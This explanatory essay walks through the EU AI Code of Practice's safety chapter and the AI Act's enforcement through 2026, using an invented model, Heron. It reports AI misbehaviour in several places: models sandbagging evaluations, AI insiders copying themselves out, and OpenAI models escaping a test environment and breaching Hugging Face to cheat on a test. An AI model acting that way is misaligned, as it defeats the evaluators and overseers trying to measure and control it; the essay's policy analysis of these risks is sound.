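The final Code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies to makers of models with systemic risk, contains ten commitments and several long appendices. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it in full. The appendix on computer security is detailed enough to specify the strength of the encryption, but the commitment on acceptable risk leaves each company to decide how much risk to accept.

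To see how these parts fit together, suppose a company that has signed the Code is training a model called Heron with 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the Act's threshold. It notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release Heron on 1 October.

### The framework

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's version of the safety frameworks that several developers had already published. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists what it must contain. The company must state when it will run quick tests during training, how much risk it will accept and why, which safeguards each level of risk calls for, and who is responsible. It must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk category than any it has built, and explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead.

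The framework must be ready within four weeks of the notice to the Commission and at least two weeks before release. For Heron, that means 29 March. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The chairs set the dates and headings, and the company supplies the content. For example, it might decide to run automated hacking tests every month, or every time the computation used for training doubles. The Office does not have to approve the framework, but the company must review it at least once a year after release, and the review must record any time the company broke its own rules.

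### Choosing the risks

Every provider must assess four specified risks. One is that the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause an accident of that kind. Another is loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model. The others are large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Manipulation stayed on the list although lobbyists had wanted its assessment to be optional.

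For everything else, the company draws up its own list of risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix gives examples, including discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material, concentration of power and animal welfare. The company then decides which risks on its list meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

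Heron might well rank job applicants unfairly, but so did much weaker models. The team could therefore conclude that discrimination is not specific to advanced capabilities and drop that risk, provided it describes its reasoning to the AI Office. This gave rights groups slightly more than the March draft did, because companies must now consider these harms. The groups had asked for a duty to assess them and did not get it.

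For each risk on its final list, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A scenario for Heron might describe a criminal gang using it to find flaws in water utilities' software. The company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

### Testing the model

Before release, the company must test Heron for each risk with methods that are at least "state of the art", and some of the testing must be open-ended, to find unexpected abilities. The company chooses the tests, but the appendix covers in some detail how to run them. Testers need suitable qualifications, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work, and enough time, which the chairs suggest should be at least 20 business days in most cases. They also need access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible.

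That last requirement exists because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still be able to carry them out. If testers only see Heron refuse to write malware, they learn nothing about what it would do for someone who had removed its refusal training. The company must therefore try at least as hard to bring out Heron's abilities as the people in its scenarios would. It must also guard against the model deliberately doing badly on the tests.

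The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and it may express these estimates as a word such as "moderate" or as a range of numbers. Suppose it puts the chance of a major cyberattack with Heron's help at between 0.1% and 1% a year, and the damage at between €1 billion and €5 billion. The expected damage is then between €1 million and €50 million a year. The highest figure is fifty times the lowest, but an official can ask where the numbers came from, which is harder to do with "moderate".

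Independent outside evaluators must also test the model for each risk, with two exceptions. The company does not need them if Heron is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days, up from two weeks in the March draft. As in that draft, the company picks the evaluators, who must be financially independent of it and protect its trade secrets. They must also know the subject and have good information security.

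A reference model is one that reached the market before the Code's publication, or one that has since gone through the whole process. The test of similarity is much like the one in the March draft, though minor gains in ability that add no material risk do not disqualify a model. Heron is more capable than the company's last model, so it does not qualify. A smaller model, Heron Mini, could qualify once Heron itself has been through the process. Siméon Campos, who founded and runs SaferAI, explained the rule in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) using Anthropic's Claude family, where a company would do most of the work on the largest model, Opus, and very little on the smaller Sonnet and Haiku.

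Soder and Oueslati had argued for outside assessment by default. The finished Code includes the four-week search they proposed but keeps the exemption for similar models. The exemption still allows comparison with older models that nobody assessed under the Code. This matters less with each generation, since new flagship models now score far above anything released before July 2025.

### Deciding whether to release it

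The company has divided cyber risk into tiers, as the Code requires. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Suppose the company measures how often a model can break into a set of simulated corporate networks, with tier 2 starting at 30% and tier 3 at 60%. Heron succeeds 48% of the time, which puts it in tier 2.

The Code also requires an "appropriate" safety margin, because testers may have missed some of the model's abilities and safeguards may fail, but it does not give a number. The company chooses 10 percentage points and treats Heron as if it had scored 58%. That puts Heron in tier 2, which the company's framework allows it to release with monitoring and refusal training. With a margin of 15 points, Heron would have been in tier 3, and the company might have had to delay it for months.

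If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This constrains the company because it must keep to a limit it wrote down earlier. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) argued that fixing the limits in advance stops companies from adjusting their risk tolerance when a release is near.

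Campos described how Anthropic changed its security standard ten days before it released Claude Opus 4, so that the standard no longer covered insiders who might steal the model. He suspected that the company was not ready to meet the old version. Anthropic said it had clarified which attackers were in scope because it understood the threats better. The Code allows a company to update its framework if it explains the changes in a changelog. The deadline of two weeks before release might prevent a last-minute change, but only if the AI Office applies it to updates as well as to the original framework, and the text is unclear on this.

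### Safeguards and security

Companies can largely choose their own safety measures, as long as these are appropriate and hold up when people try to get round them. The chairs give examples, such as filtering the training data, monitoring users and releasing the model to vetted customers first.

The Code is more specific about computer security. The company must protect Heron against insiders and against a criminal group, which the glossary defines as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. Insiders include AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. An appendix lists measures including multi-factor authentication, at least 256-bit encryption, background checks and a review of access rights every six months. The company may use other measures if they achieve the same objective.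 It decides whether to defend against a foreign intelligence service as well, which would be much harder to keep out.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one, because securing it would then achieve little.

### The report to the AI Office

The company must give the AI Office a report on Heron by the day it releases the model. In the report, it must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions it no longer would. It must include the test results, at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and any reports by outside evaluators that confidentiality allows. The company must also describe how it intends Heron to behave, including the standing instructions it gives the model, and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

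If the Office believes that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a short interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. In Heron's case, the public could have been using the model for three weeks before officials saw all the test results. The Office does not have to approve the release. Companies had worried during the drafting that outside testing would turn into pre-approval, but the final text does not require it.

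The public sees much less than the Office, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticised this because it limits outside scrutiny. Campos expected companies to leave their risk estimates out of the summaries, since no company wants to publish the probability that its product will contribute to deaths.

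### Who answers for the risks inside the company

The company must assign responsibility for risk at every level, and the Code presumes that it has done so if it adopts the following structure. A committee of the board, or an independent body, oversees risk. Senior managers who run research or products own the risks their work creates. An executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors how they manage those risks, and an audit function checks the whole system. Banks and airlines have similar arrangements. This part of the Code surprised Campos most, because it was the biggest change from what AI companies were doing.

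The company should also have a "healthy risk culture", which is harder to enforce. CSET wrote that companies commit not to retaliate against employees who take concerns to the authorities, but the Code lists this only as an example of a healthy culture. Campos said that whistleblower protection was in the first three drafts but was removed from the fourth, probably under pressure from a large company, though he was not sure. The chairs recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for whistleblowers because existing EU law left gaps.

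### After release

The company must keep monitoring how people use Heron. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It may choose the evaluators by its own published criteria. It cannot retaliate against those who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

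If something goes seriously wrong, the company has to report it to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate. The time allowed depends on the harm:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
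| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit for an initial report starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. Suppose it learns on 3 November that a gang used Heron to break into a hospital's network. It must report the breach by 8 November. If a patient died as a result, the ten-day limit for deaths also applies, but the breach report is still due by 8 November. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

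The reporting rules cover fundamental rights, which play little part when a company chooses which risks to test for. A company that left discrimination off its list would still have to report a serious case of it if its model had led to a breach of EU law.

Campos compared incident reporting with aviation, where investigators learned from accidents that human error mattered more than the mechanical faults engineers had focused on. He also recalled that AI companies kept a 2023 promise to the White House to set up email addresses for reporting vulnerabilities, but that almost none of them fixed the problems when somebody tested the system.

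The company must keep its main technical documentation for at least ten years after release and its incident records for at least five.

### Is "prescriptive" the right word?

Much of the Code is prescriptive. The chairs set the dates, the four compulsory risks, the contents of the report and most of the security measures, but the company chooses its tests, its safeguards and, most importantly, its limit on acceptable risk.

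Food safety law works in a similar way. A European food factory must identify the hazards in its own production, decide where to control them and keep records for inspectors. Scholars of regulation call this management-based regulation, because the law governs how a company manages risk and leaves the details to the people who know the process. But EU food law also sets some limits itself, such as the quantity of listeria allowed in ready-to-eat food. The Code sets no comparable limit, for example a probability of a deadly pandemic above which a company must not release a model. Food law would be much weaker if factories could choose their own listeria limits, even if they kept good records.

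Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 apply whether or not a company signs. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate a model even before its release. A company that sets an absurdly high limit on acceptable risk could meet most of the Code's formal requirements and still breach its duty to mitigate systemic risks. The Commission would then have to prove that the limit was absurd, which is much harder than proving that a report was late.

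Signing does not give complete protection either. According to the Code's objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET wrote that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act, but the Act attaches the formal presumption to harmonised standards. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the benefits of signing as less paperwork and more legal certainty than signatories would have if they proved compliance by other means.

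Campos offered some evidence that the law behind the Code makes a difference. Company representatives had told him that they gave the Code much higher priority than voluntary promises such as those they made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. He said that companies are not against safety but rarely put it first, and that regulation makes it a higher priority.

The chairs wanted these rules to apply to few companies. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, they said they had drafted the chapter assuming that it would cover only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to narrow the scope, for instance by updating the threshold. Campos said the chairs had publicly suggested 10^26, which would leave Heron out.

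In the same statement as this request, the chairs repeated the June letter's call for a larger AI Office. They also asked for much higher pay for technical experts, recruiters who would travel to California to find them, and a unit to follow developments at the frontier of AI. This request alone looks like a preference for light regulation, but the chairs also wanted the state to know a great deal about a few very dangerous models. That is what one would expect of people who favour light regulation except where there is a risk of catastrophe, and also of anyone running a small regulator.

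### Nested commitments

Campos praised the Code for mostly setting goals and checking whether companies have reached them, rather than prescribing the means. He saw the freedom this leaves companies as a strength, because they could find better ways to reduce risk than any the drafters had thought of.

Campos thought the Code's structure made it difficult for companies to game its flexible rules. Each detailed measure serves a broader commitment, and all the commitments serve the aim of keeping systemic risk acceptable. A company that follows the wording of a measure but defeats its purpose therefore fails to meet the commitment.

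Suppose Heron's developer runs hundreds of hacking tests but gives the model only a few minutes for each, so that it looks harmless. A rule requiring "at least 200 tests" would not prevent this. Under the Code, the company has run its tests but has not made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities, so neither its risk estimate nor its decision to release is sound. The chairs reinforced this with a principle that everyone should interpret the measures in light of the objective to assess and reduce systemic risk.

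This structure works well against a company that cheats on the tests, but less well against one that is tolerant of risk. Its top-level aim is to keep risk acceptable, and the company defines "acceptable". If the company sets a lenient limit, all the measures below that aim can work as intended and still lead to a dangerous release. The company must justify the limit, so the AI Office can dispute its reasoning, but the only higher commitment the Office can appeal to is the Act itself.

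The approach also depends on officials who can recognize that the tests were too short and are prepared to say so to a company with far more lawyers. The same flexibility makes it harder for an honest company to know in advance whether it has done enough, a problem that a fixed number of tests would avoid.

Campos accepted a large role for officials. The phrase "state of the art" recurs throughout the Code, and he expected the AI Office to keep updating what it means. If researchers developed a better method, he thought the Office might require companies to use it within eight to twelve months. SaferAI does this kind of research, so he had a stake in the outcome. More's Extropians would have objected to almost every part of a process in which an official reads a paper, decides that it represents the best available knowledge and tells private companies to apply it. Campos likes flexible rules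 because they are harder to game, and he trusts a regulator to decide whether companies have followed them.

### Who signed, and why

In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 organisations that had signed the whole Code, and by September it listed 21. Eight names had gone, including Lawise, Humane Technology and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta had joined. None of the eight was a leading developer. The remaining signatories include the large American companies, apart from Meta and xAI, and European ones such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Mistral AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list. Most of the 21 probably do not make models with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not affect them.

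Anthropic welcomed the Code, saying it advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and that the required frameworks would build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, first published almost two years earlier. It also stressed flexibility, because the industry was still working out how to assess these risks. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI said signing would reinforce safety measures it had already pioneered, including the Preparedness Framework it published in 2023. Much of the rest of the announcement was about data centres, schools and start-ups, and it complained that regulation had too often been the focus in Europe. A year later, shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

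Google signed with more reservations. It said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final text was closer to Europe's economic goals than the early drafts, but it still worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets.

Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Shah, 2025) reports that the company said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". xAI also called the copyright provisions an over-reach. It must now show in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. One would expect this choice from someone who dislikes regulation but makes an exception for catastrophe, but xAI also has obvious commercial reasons to avoid copyright rules.

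*Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, explained the company's refusal by saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about uncertainty has some force because the Code often relies on words such as "appropriate". The complaint about scope is harder to judge because it depends on how much detail one thinks a general duty implies. The Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention board committees or five random samples from each test. Kroet noted that companies outside the Code would face more inspections.

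### How far it goes beyond what companies already did

OpenAI and Anthropic presented the Code as a continuation of their own work. CSET disagreed, writing that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". It cited one assessment that found that companies had hardly ever defined how much risk they would accept, and another that found that fewer than half of the companies it examined reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism.

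Both descriptions can be partly right. When Campos compared companies, he found that each had picked some good practices and ignored others. One tested for manipulation and another did not, and the same was true of cyberattacks. A company could therefore recognise much of its own framework in the Code and still have to adopt its competitors' practices.

He thought the rules on accepting risk were close to existing practice, although companies would now have to say in advance how they would measure their limits. He believed that xAI's framework had no commitment to stop, though he was not certain. Testing was one of the industry's strengths, but companies did not always publish the results in time. Google, for example, had released Gemini 2.5 well before the document describing its safety tests.

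Other parts of the Code were newer. Companies almost never published the scenarios they were worried about, which made it difficult for outsiders to criticise their limits. Meta was the exception, though it refused to sign the Code. Some companies had probably estimated risks internally, but none published the figures. Few frameworks had anything like the Code's rules on responsibility inside the company.

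The claim that the Code mostly turned company frameworks into law is therefore right about its basic structure and the four compulsory risks, but less convincing about the amount of work required. The signatures of most leading American companies do not prove that the Code required little of them, since these companies had spent months getting the drafts changed and would have had to comply with the Act anyway.

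Campos, a safety advocate, was most enthusiastic about the parts of the Code that went furthest beyond what companies were already doing, especially the scenarios and the risk estimates. He also had doubts about what the EU could achieve alone. He expected the worst companies to do as little as they could get away with, and thought the Code would do more to improve the best companies than to force the worst to catch up.

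## Delay, simplification and enforcement, August 2025 to December 2026

The chief executives who asked the Commission for a two-year pause in July 2025 wanted it to cover both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. A year later, only the high-risk rules had been delayed. The Commission gained its powers over model providers on the original date, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's newsletter, WSGR Data Advisor (2026), noted.

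### What the omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act and EU laws on aviation and machinery, and is known as the AI omnibus because it changes several laws at once. It gives companies that make software for marking exams or ranking job applicants 16 months longer to comply than the Act originally did, and those that build AI into regulated products an extra year. Lawmakers explained in the preamble that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities and certifiers who would check it. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extension to August 2025. They published their first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

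Lawmakers had no reason to delay the rules for general-purpose models over missing standards. The Commission had not requested standards for these models by October 2026, because it treats the Code as the practical way to comply. The rules had also applied to providers since August 2025, so a pause would have suspended law already in force.

The omnibus also loosened some of the remaining rules. The Act had treated AI as high-risk if it served as a safety component in certain products, and lawmakers narrowed that term to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. The term still covers a camera that stops a saw when it detects a hand, but not one that checks the paint on finished furniture. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure it. Some concessions for small businesses now extend to somewhat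 larger ones.

Other parts of the omnibus are stricter than the original Act. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Rights groups had failed to get these harms onto the Code's compulsory list of risks, and the ban gave them some of what they had wanted.

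Lawmakers also expanded the AI Office's remit. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that, under the new rules, the Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. For example, it would supervise a chatbot that OpenAI built on its own model, while national authorities would supervise a tutoring app that a Spanish start-up built on the same model. There are exceptions for areas such as policing, border control and the courts. For the systems it supervises, the Office can carry out inspections, appoint outside experts and impose periodic penalties, according to the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados.

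Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45 when it adopted its negotiating position. Talks with the governments then broke down over machinery and medical devices, which the centre-right, with German support, wanted to leave to existing product law. The final text removed the overlap between the AI Act and product law for machinery. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, compared with 23 in the first vote. Most members still accepted the delay, but many more would not vote for the whole package.

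### Safety groups and the high-risk rules

The delayed rules have little to do with catastrophe, so safety advocates' reactions to the delay are a fair test of whether they care only about catastrophe. If they do, they should have said little about it. CeSIA objected, as described earlier, but the other safety groups were much quieter.

The main campaign against the omnibus came from rights and consumer groups. In July 2025 more than 50 organisations and experts signed a letter against delaying or reopening the Act. According to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025), it was drafted by CDT Europe, BEUC, EDRi and ECNL, which works on the law governing civil society. In April 2026 EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026) objected that the Commission, Parliament and Council had all proposed changes that would weaken the public bodies that protect fundamental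 rights, including their oversight of AI that the police use.

Pour Demain, SaferAI and The Future Society are not among the signatories on Amnesty's copy of the rights groups' April letter, which covered the high-risk rules. A year earlier, Pour Demain and The Future Society had signed the rights groups' letter about the Code for general-purpose models. This fits the exception explanation, but it is thin evidence, since groups sign what their allies send them and small organisations have to choose their subjects.

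FLI's public position is less clear. Its newsletter reported the vote on Parliament's position in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* and the collapse of the talks in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, both without comment. The second issue also relayed a warning from German Social Democrats that cuts to the industrial rules would leave gaps in protection. The newsletter summarises all other people's articles in the same neutral tone, so the lack of comment is little evidence of FLI's opinion. But in 2023 FLI had argued in its own name that companies should not decide whether their recruitment software was risky. In the spring of 2026, while Parliament and governments negotiated over those rules, it wrote a detailed submission on the policing of general-purpose models.

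None of these groups welcomed the delay or offered to give up the high-risk rules in exchange for stronger model rules. Doing either would have been the clearest sign that they saw catastrophe as the only good reason to regulate. Specialisation explains their conduct about as well as indifference to other harms does.

### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

The AI Office has three main powers over model providers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as escalating steps. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93 it can order a provider to comply, reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

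Fines under Article 101 back up all three. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with turnover above €500 million, 3% of turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, and one with €100 million could owe up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. A provider can be fined for ignoring or misleading the Office even if its model is safe.

The Office intended to work with companies before resorting to fines. During the first year it had received information from providers and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and companies discuss how to improve the companies' practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reported that the Office expected these dialogues to intensify after August and would use formal powers where they proved insufficient. This cooperative approach suits a small regulator, but it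 also lets companies delay changes by prolonging the talks.

The Office also opened several reporting channels. Anyone can submit a complaint, businesses that build on a model can report its provider, and employees can use a confidential whistleblower tool, which the Code's chairs had recommended.

### What the Future of Life Institute asked for in April 2026

The Act gives little detail on how an evaluation or an enforcement case should proceed. In March 2026 the Commission published a draft implementing regulation, a lower-level law that fills in procedure, and invited comments. FLI's reply, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), supported several of the draft's strongest provisions and proposed seven changes.

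The most intrusive provision that Uuk supported was already in the draft. The Act lets the Commission examine a model through an API (the interface that customers' software uses) or through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The draft specified that the Commission could obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. The Commission could also get access to the infrastructure that hosts the model and every kind of access that the provider's own employees have.

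Uuk argued for this on the grounds that a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited access to information it needed. An evaluator who can only question a model may be unable to tell whether it is weak or pretending to be, but one with the weights can at least look inside it for signs of pretence.

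He also supported a rule that would let the Commission require providers to switch off any logging that could track its tests. Otherwise a company could see which dangerous abilities it was testing for and train the model to hide them.

Uuk wanted the draft to go further on access in one respect, by letting the Commission test a model both with its safeguards and before the company adds them. The Code already requires providers to give their outside evaluators such versions, so his proposal would have given the Commission the same access.

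His proposals on interim measures were more consequential. These are temporary orders that a regulator can impose before finishing an investigation. The draft allowed them, "including" orders to keep a model off the market, and Uuk asked the Commission to state explicitly that they also apply to models already on sale. Suppose officials find that Heron, the invented model from the previous section, helps people design pathogens, and it has already been on sale for a month. Without that change, its provider could argue that the draft was written for unreleased models and keep selling Heron while lawyers debate the wording.

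The draft also confined interim measures to the period before the Commission opens formal proceedings, so the Commission would have lost the power to impose them just as it began a serious investigation. Uuk called the limit arbitrary and asked for its removal, since investigating a complex model could take a long time.

A company that has paid a single fine has less reason to hurry if each extra week of sales is profitable, whereas a periodic penalty grows with delay. At €5 million a day, it reaches €150 million after 30 days. The Act and the draft both mention periodic penalties but, unlike the EU's laws on large online platforms, do not give the grounds, procedure or maximum for them. Uuk asked the Commission to fill the gap, and the omnibus later let the Office impose periodic penalties for the AI systems it supervises.

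The draft had no provision for publishing results. Uuk wanted the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation's findings, with trade secrets removed, and to let civil society groups, researchers and affected businesses submit evidence during a case. He argued that Parliament and the press could not otherwise judge whether the Commission was doing its job. He also asked it to allow longer evaluations for models with systemic risk and to protect the identity of businesses that complain, because a model's provider could charge them more or cut off their access.

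#### Independence rules for evaluators

Uuk's longest recommendation concerned the experts the Commission would appoint. Under the draft, officials would "take into account" an expert's ties to the industry in the previous 12 months, such as contracts or shared ownership. Uuk pointed out that this left out research grants, free computing power and seats on advisory boards, and that experts would not have to declare their interests.

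He compared the draft with the rules of two EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) bars anyone who worked for a drug company in the previous three years from serving as an expert. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) requires its experts to declare a wide range of interests from the previous five years. Both agencies publish the declarations.

Uuk adapted those rules because so few people know how to test the most advanced models. Until 2 August 2028, an engineer could start evaluating as soon as all ties to AI companies had ended. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the past 12 months would exclude an expert. For conflicts 12 to 36 months old, officials would consider only those with the company whose model was being evaluated. An engineer who left Heron's developer in January 2029 could not evaluate anyone's model until January 2030, and officials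 would consider the old job in any evaluation of that developer's models before January 2032.

All experts would publish declarations of their own and close relatives' interests, covering three years. They could not work for a provider for 12 months after their appointment ended, a rule meant to discourage evaluators from writing favourable reports in the hope of a job.

The weak point is the transitional period until August 2028, during which someone could evaluate a former employer's products while still having friends there and perhaps owing their good reputation to the company. The one-year ban on returning to the industry would reduce the temptation to favour the company, but it would also deter some of the engineers the exemption is meant to attract. Uuk accepted that trade-off because otherwise there might have been almost no competent evaluators in 2026.

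#### How far beyond the draft

FLI mostly endorsed the Commission's existing proposals on logging and access to weights, so its support shows only that it did not object to a very powerful inspector. It went further than the Commission on interim measures, publication, deeper access and conflicts of interest. It also asked the Commission to fill a gap the Act had left on periodic penalties.

Every one of these requests would give officials more power, make it harder for companies to influence them, or make companies more open to public scrutiny. That is very hard to reconcile with an inherited dislike of state direction. Adaptation to Brussels explains the style of the requests better than their substance. Uuk defended nearly every point with an EU precedent, from medicines to competition law, as a skilled Brussels lobbyist would, but he could have used the same precedents to defend a more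 modest list. He did not repeat FLI's 2022 demand for certification before release, though a consultation about procedure was not the place for it.

### Who works at the AI Office

These powers depend on people who can use them, and published counts of those people differ because they cover different groups:

| Date | Staff | What the number covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | The whole AI Office | Transformer |
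| Before August 2026 | More than 140 | The whole AI Office, with over 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| 31 July 2026 | 38 | The enforcement team announced that day | McNeil |

The official figure comes from Virkkunen's answer to a Polish member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Associated Press article *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes a new team of 38. That matches a Commission official's count of safety staff in the whole Office, so McNeil was probably describing the safety unit under a new name. The count of 36 comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). All of these figures put the number of specialists in dangerous capabilities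 at around 40.

In December 2024 Voss called for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units, which had a combined 72 in 2026. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, employed about 250 people in August 2025, though it had no comparable law to enforce. FLI donates to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.

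The EU was partly responsible for the Office's hiring problems. It advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, which is good pay in most of Europe but far below what AI companies offer. Staff must be EU citizens, and officials feel pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and Uuk said that some candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited. In autumn 2025 the Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Mätzler reports that it has since appointed the adviser. The Office has also bought outside help through a tender worth just over €9 million for contractors to help assess the risks of models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

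#### The objection about effective altruism

In March 2026 the regulatory news service MLex published *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi reported that many officials in the safety unit had links to effective altruism and that its focus on catastrophe had growing influence in the Office. He contrasted this focus with an AI ethics tradition centred on human rights and suggested that the choice between them could affect how the EU regulates AI companies.

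The worry is reasonable because enforcement involves much discretion. The Office is small and cannot check everything, so its officials must choose which companies to question and about what. Heron's developer may leave discrimination off its list of systemic risks and give the Office a page of reasons. An official who thinks mostly about pandemics might accept those reasons without much thought and spend the next month on the bioweapons tests. The company would then feel little pressure over discrimination, even though neither the Act nor the Code had changed.

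Rights groups also lacked a formal place to complain about such choices. In spring 2026, 35 organisations and researchers protested that, seven months after applications closed, the Commission had still not set up the Advisory Forum, through which civil society is supposed to advise on the Act. Farrell of Pour Demain also wanted the EU to strengthen the Forum, the scientific panel and outside testing.

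One answer to the objection is that lawmakers defined systemic risk and the drafters of the Code chose the four compulsory risks, so a safety unit that concentrates on those four is following its instructions. The Office also has other units, and it sent its first formal requests about copyright to far more companies than could have systemic-risk models. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, although she was answering a question about capacity, not about their beliefs.

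The hiring rules probably explain part of the pattern. The Office needed EU citizens who could test advanced models and would accept a fraction of industry pay. People who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe have a strong reason to take such a job. Much of the relevant expertise also developed around the safety field, so avoiding everyone with links to effective altruism would have made the pool even smaller.

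"Links" can mean a career devoted to the movement or attendance at a single conference, so the report does not show how many officials share the movement's priorities. If the report is right, though, it fits poorly with the inheritance claim, which suggests that people from this community would avoid jobs in which they exercise state power. Bertuzzi is concerned that they may use that power too selectively.

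### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment. According to Stan, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did this to cheat on the test they were taking. Until then, defenders of the Code's rules on loss of control had relied mostly on laboratory experiments and forecasts.

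According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post and called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI did report the incident to the Office, so he was presumably objecting that the blog post came first. Uuk called for preventive action in the same month that CeSIA wrote to von der Leyen.

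Safety advocates changed the emphasis of their demands more than the content. In April, Uuk had wanted the Commission to have the legal means to act quickly against a dangerous model. From August it had most of the powers it needed, and the advocates turned to whether it would use them. The November letter to heads of government addressed this question, covering measures up to removing models from the market. Benifei, who is not a safety advocate, had asked for a more active Office three months earlier, so the advocates' support for recalls was more distinctive than their general call for enforcement.

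#### The first requests for information

The formal requests of 24 August covered security, safety and copyright. In Henning (2026), *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. She did not name the companies and said that not every provider had received these questions, because the Office had been in close contact with some of them for months.

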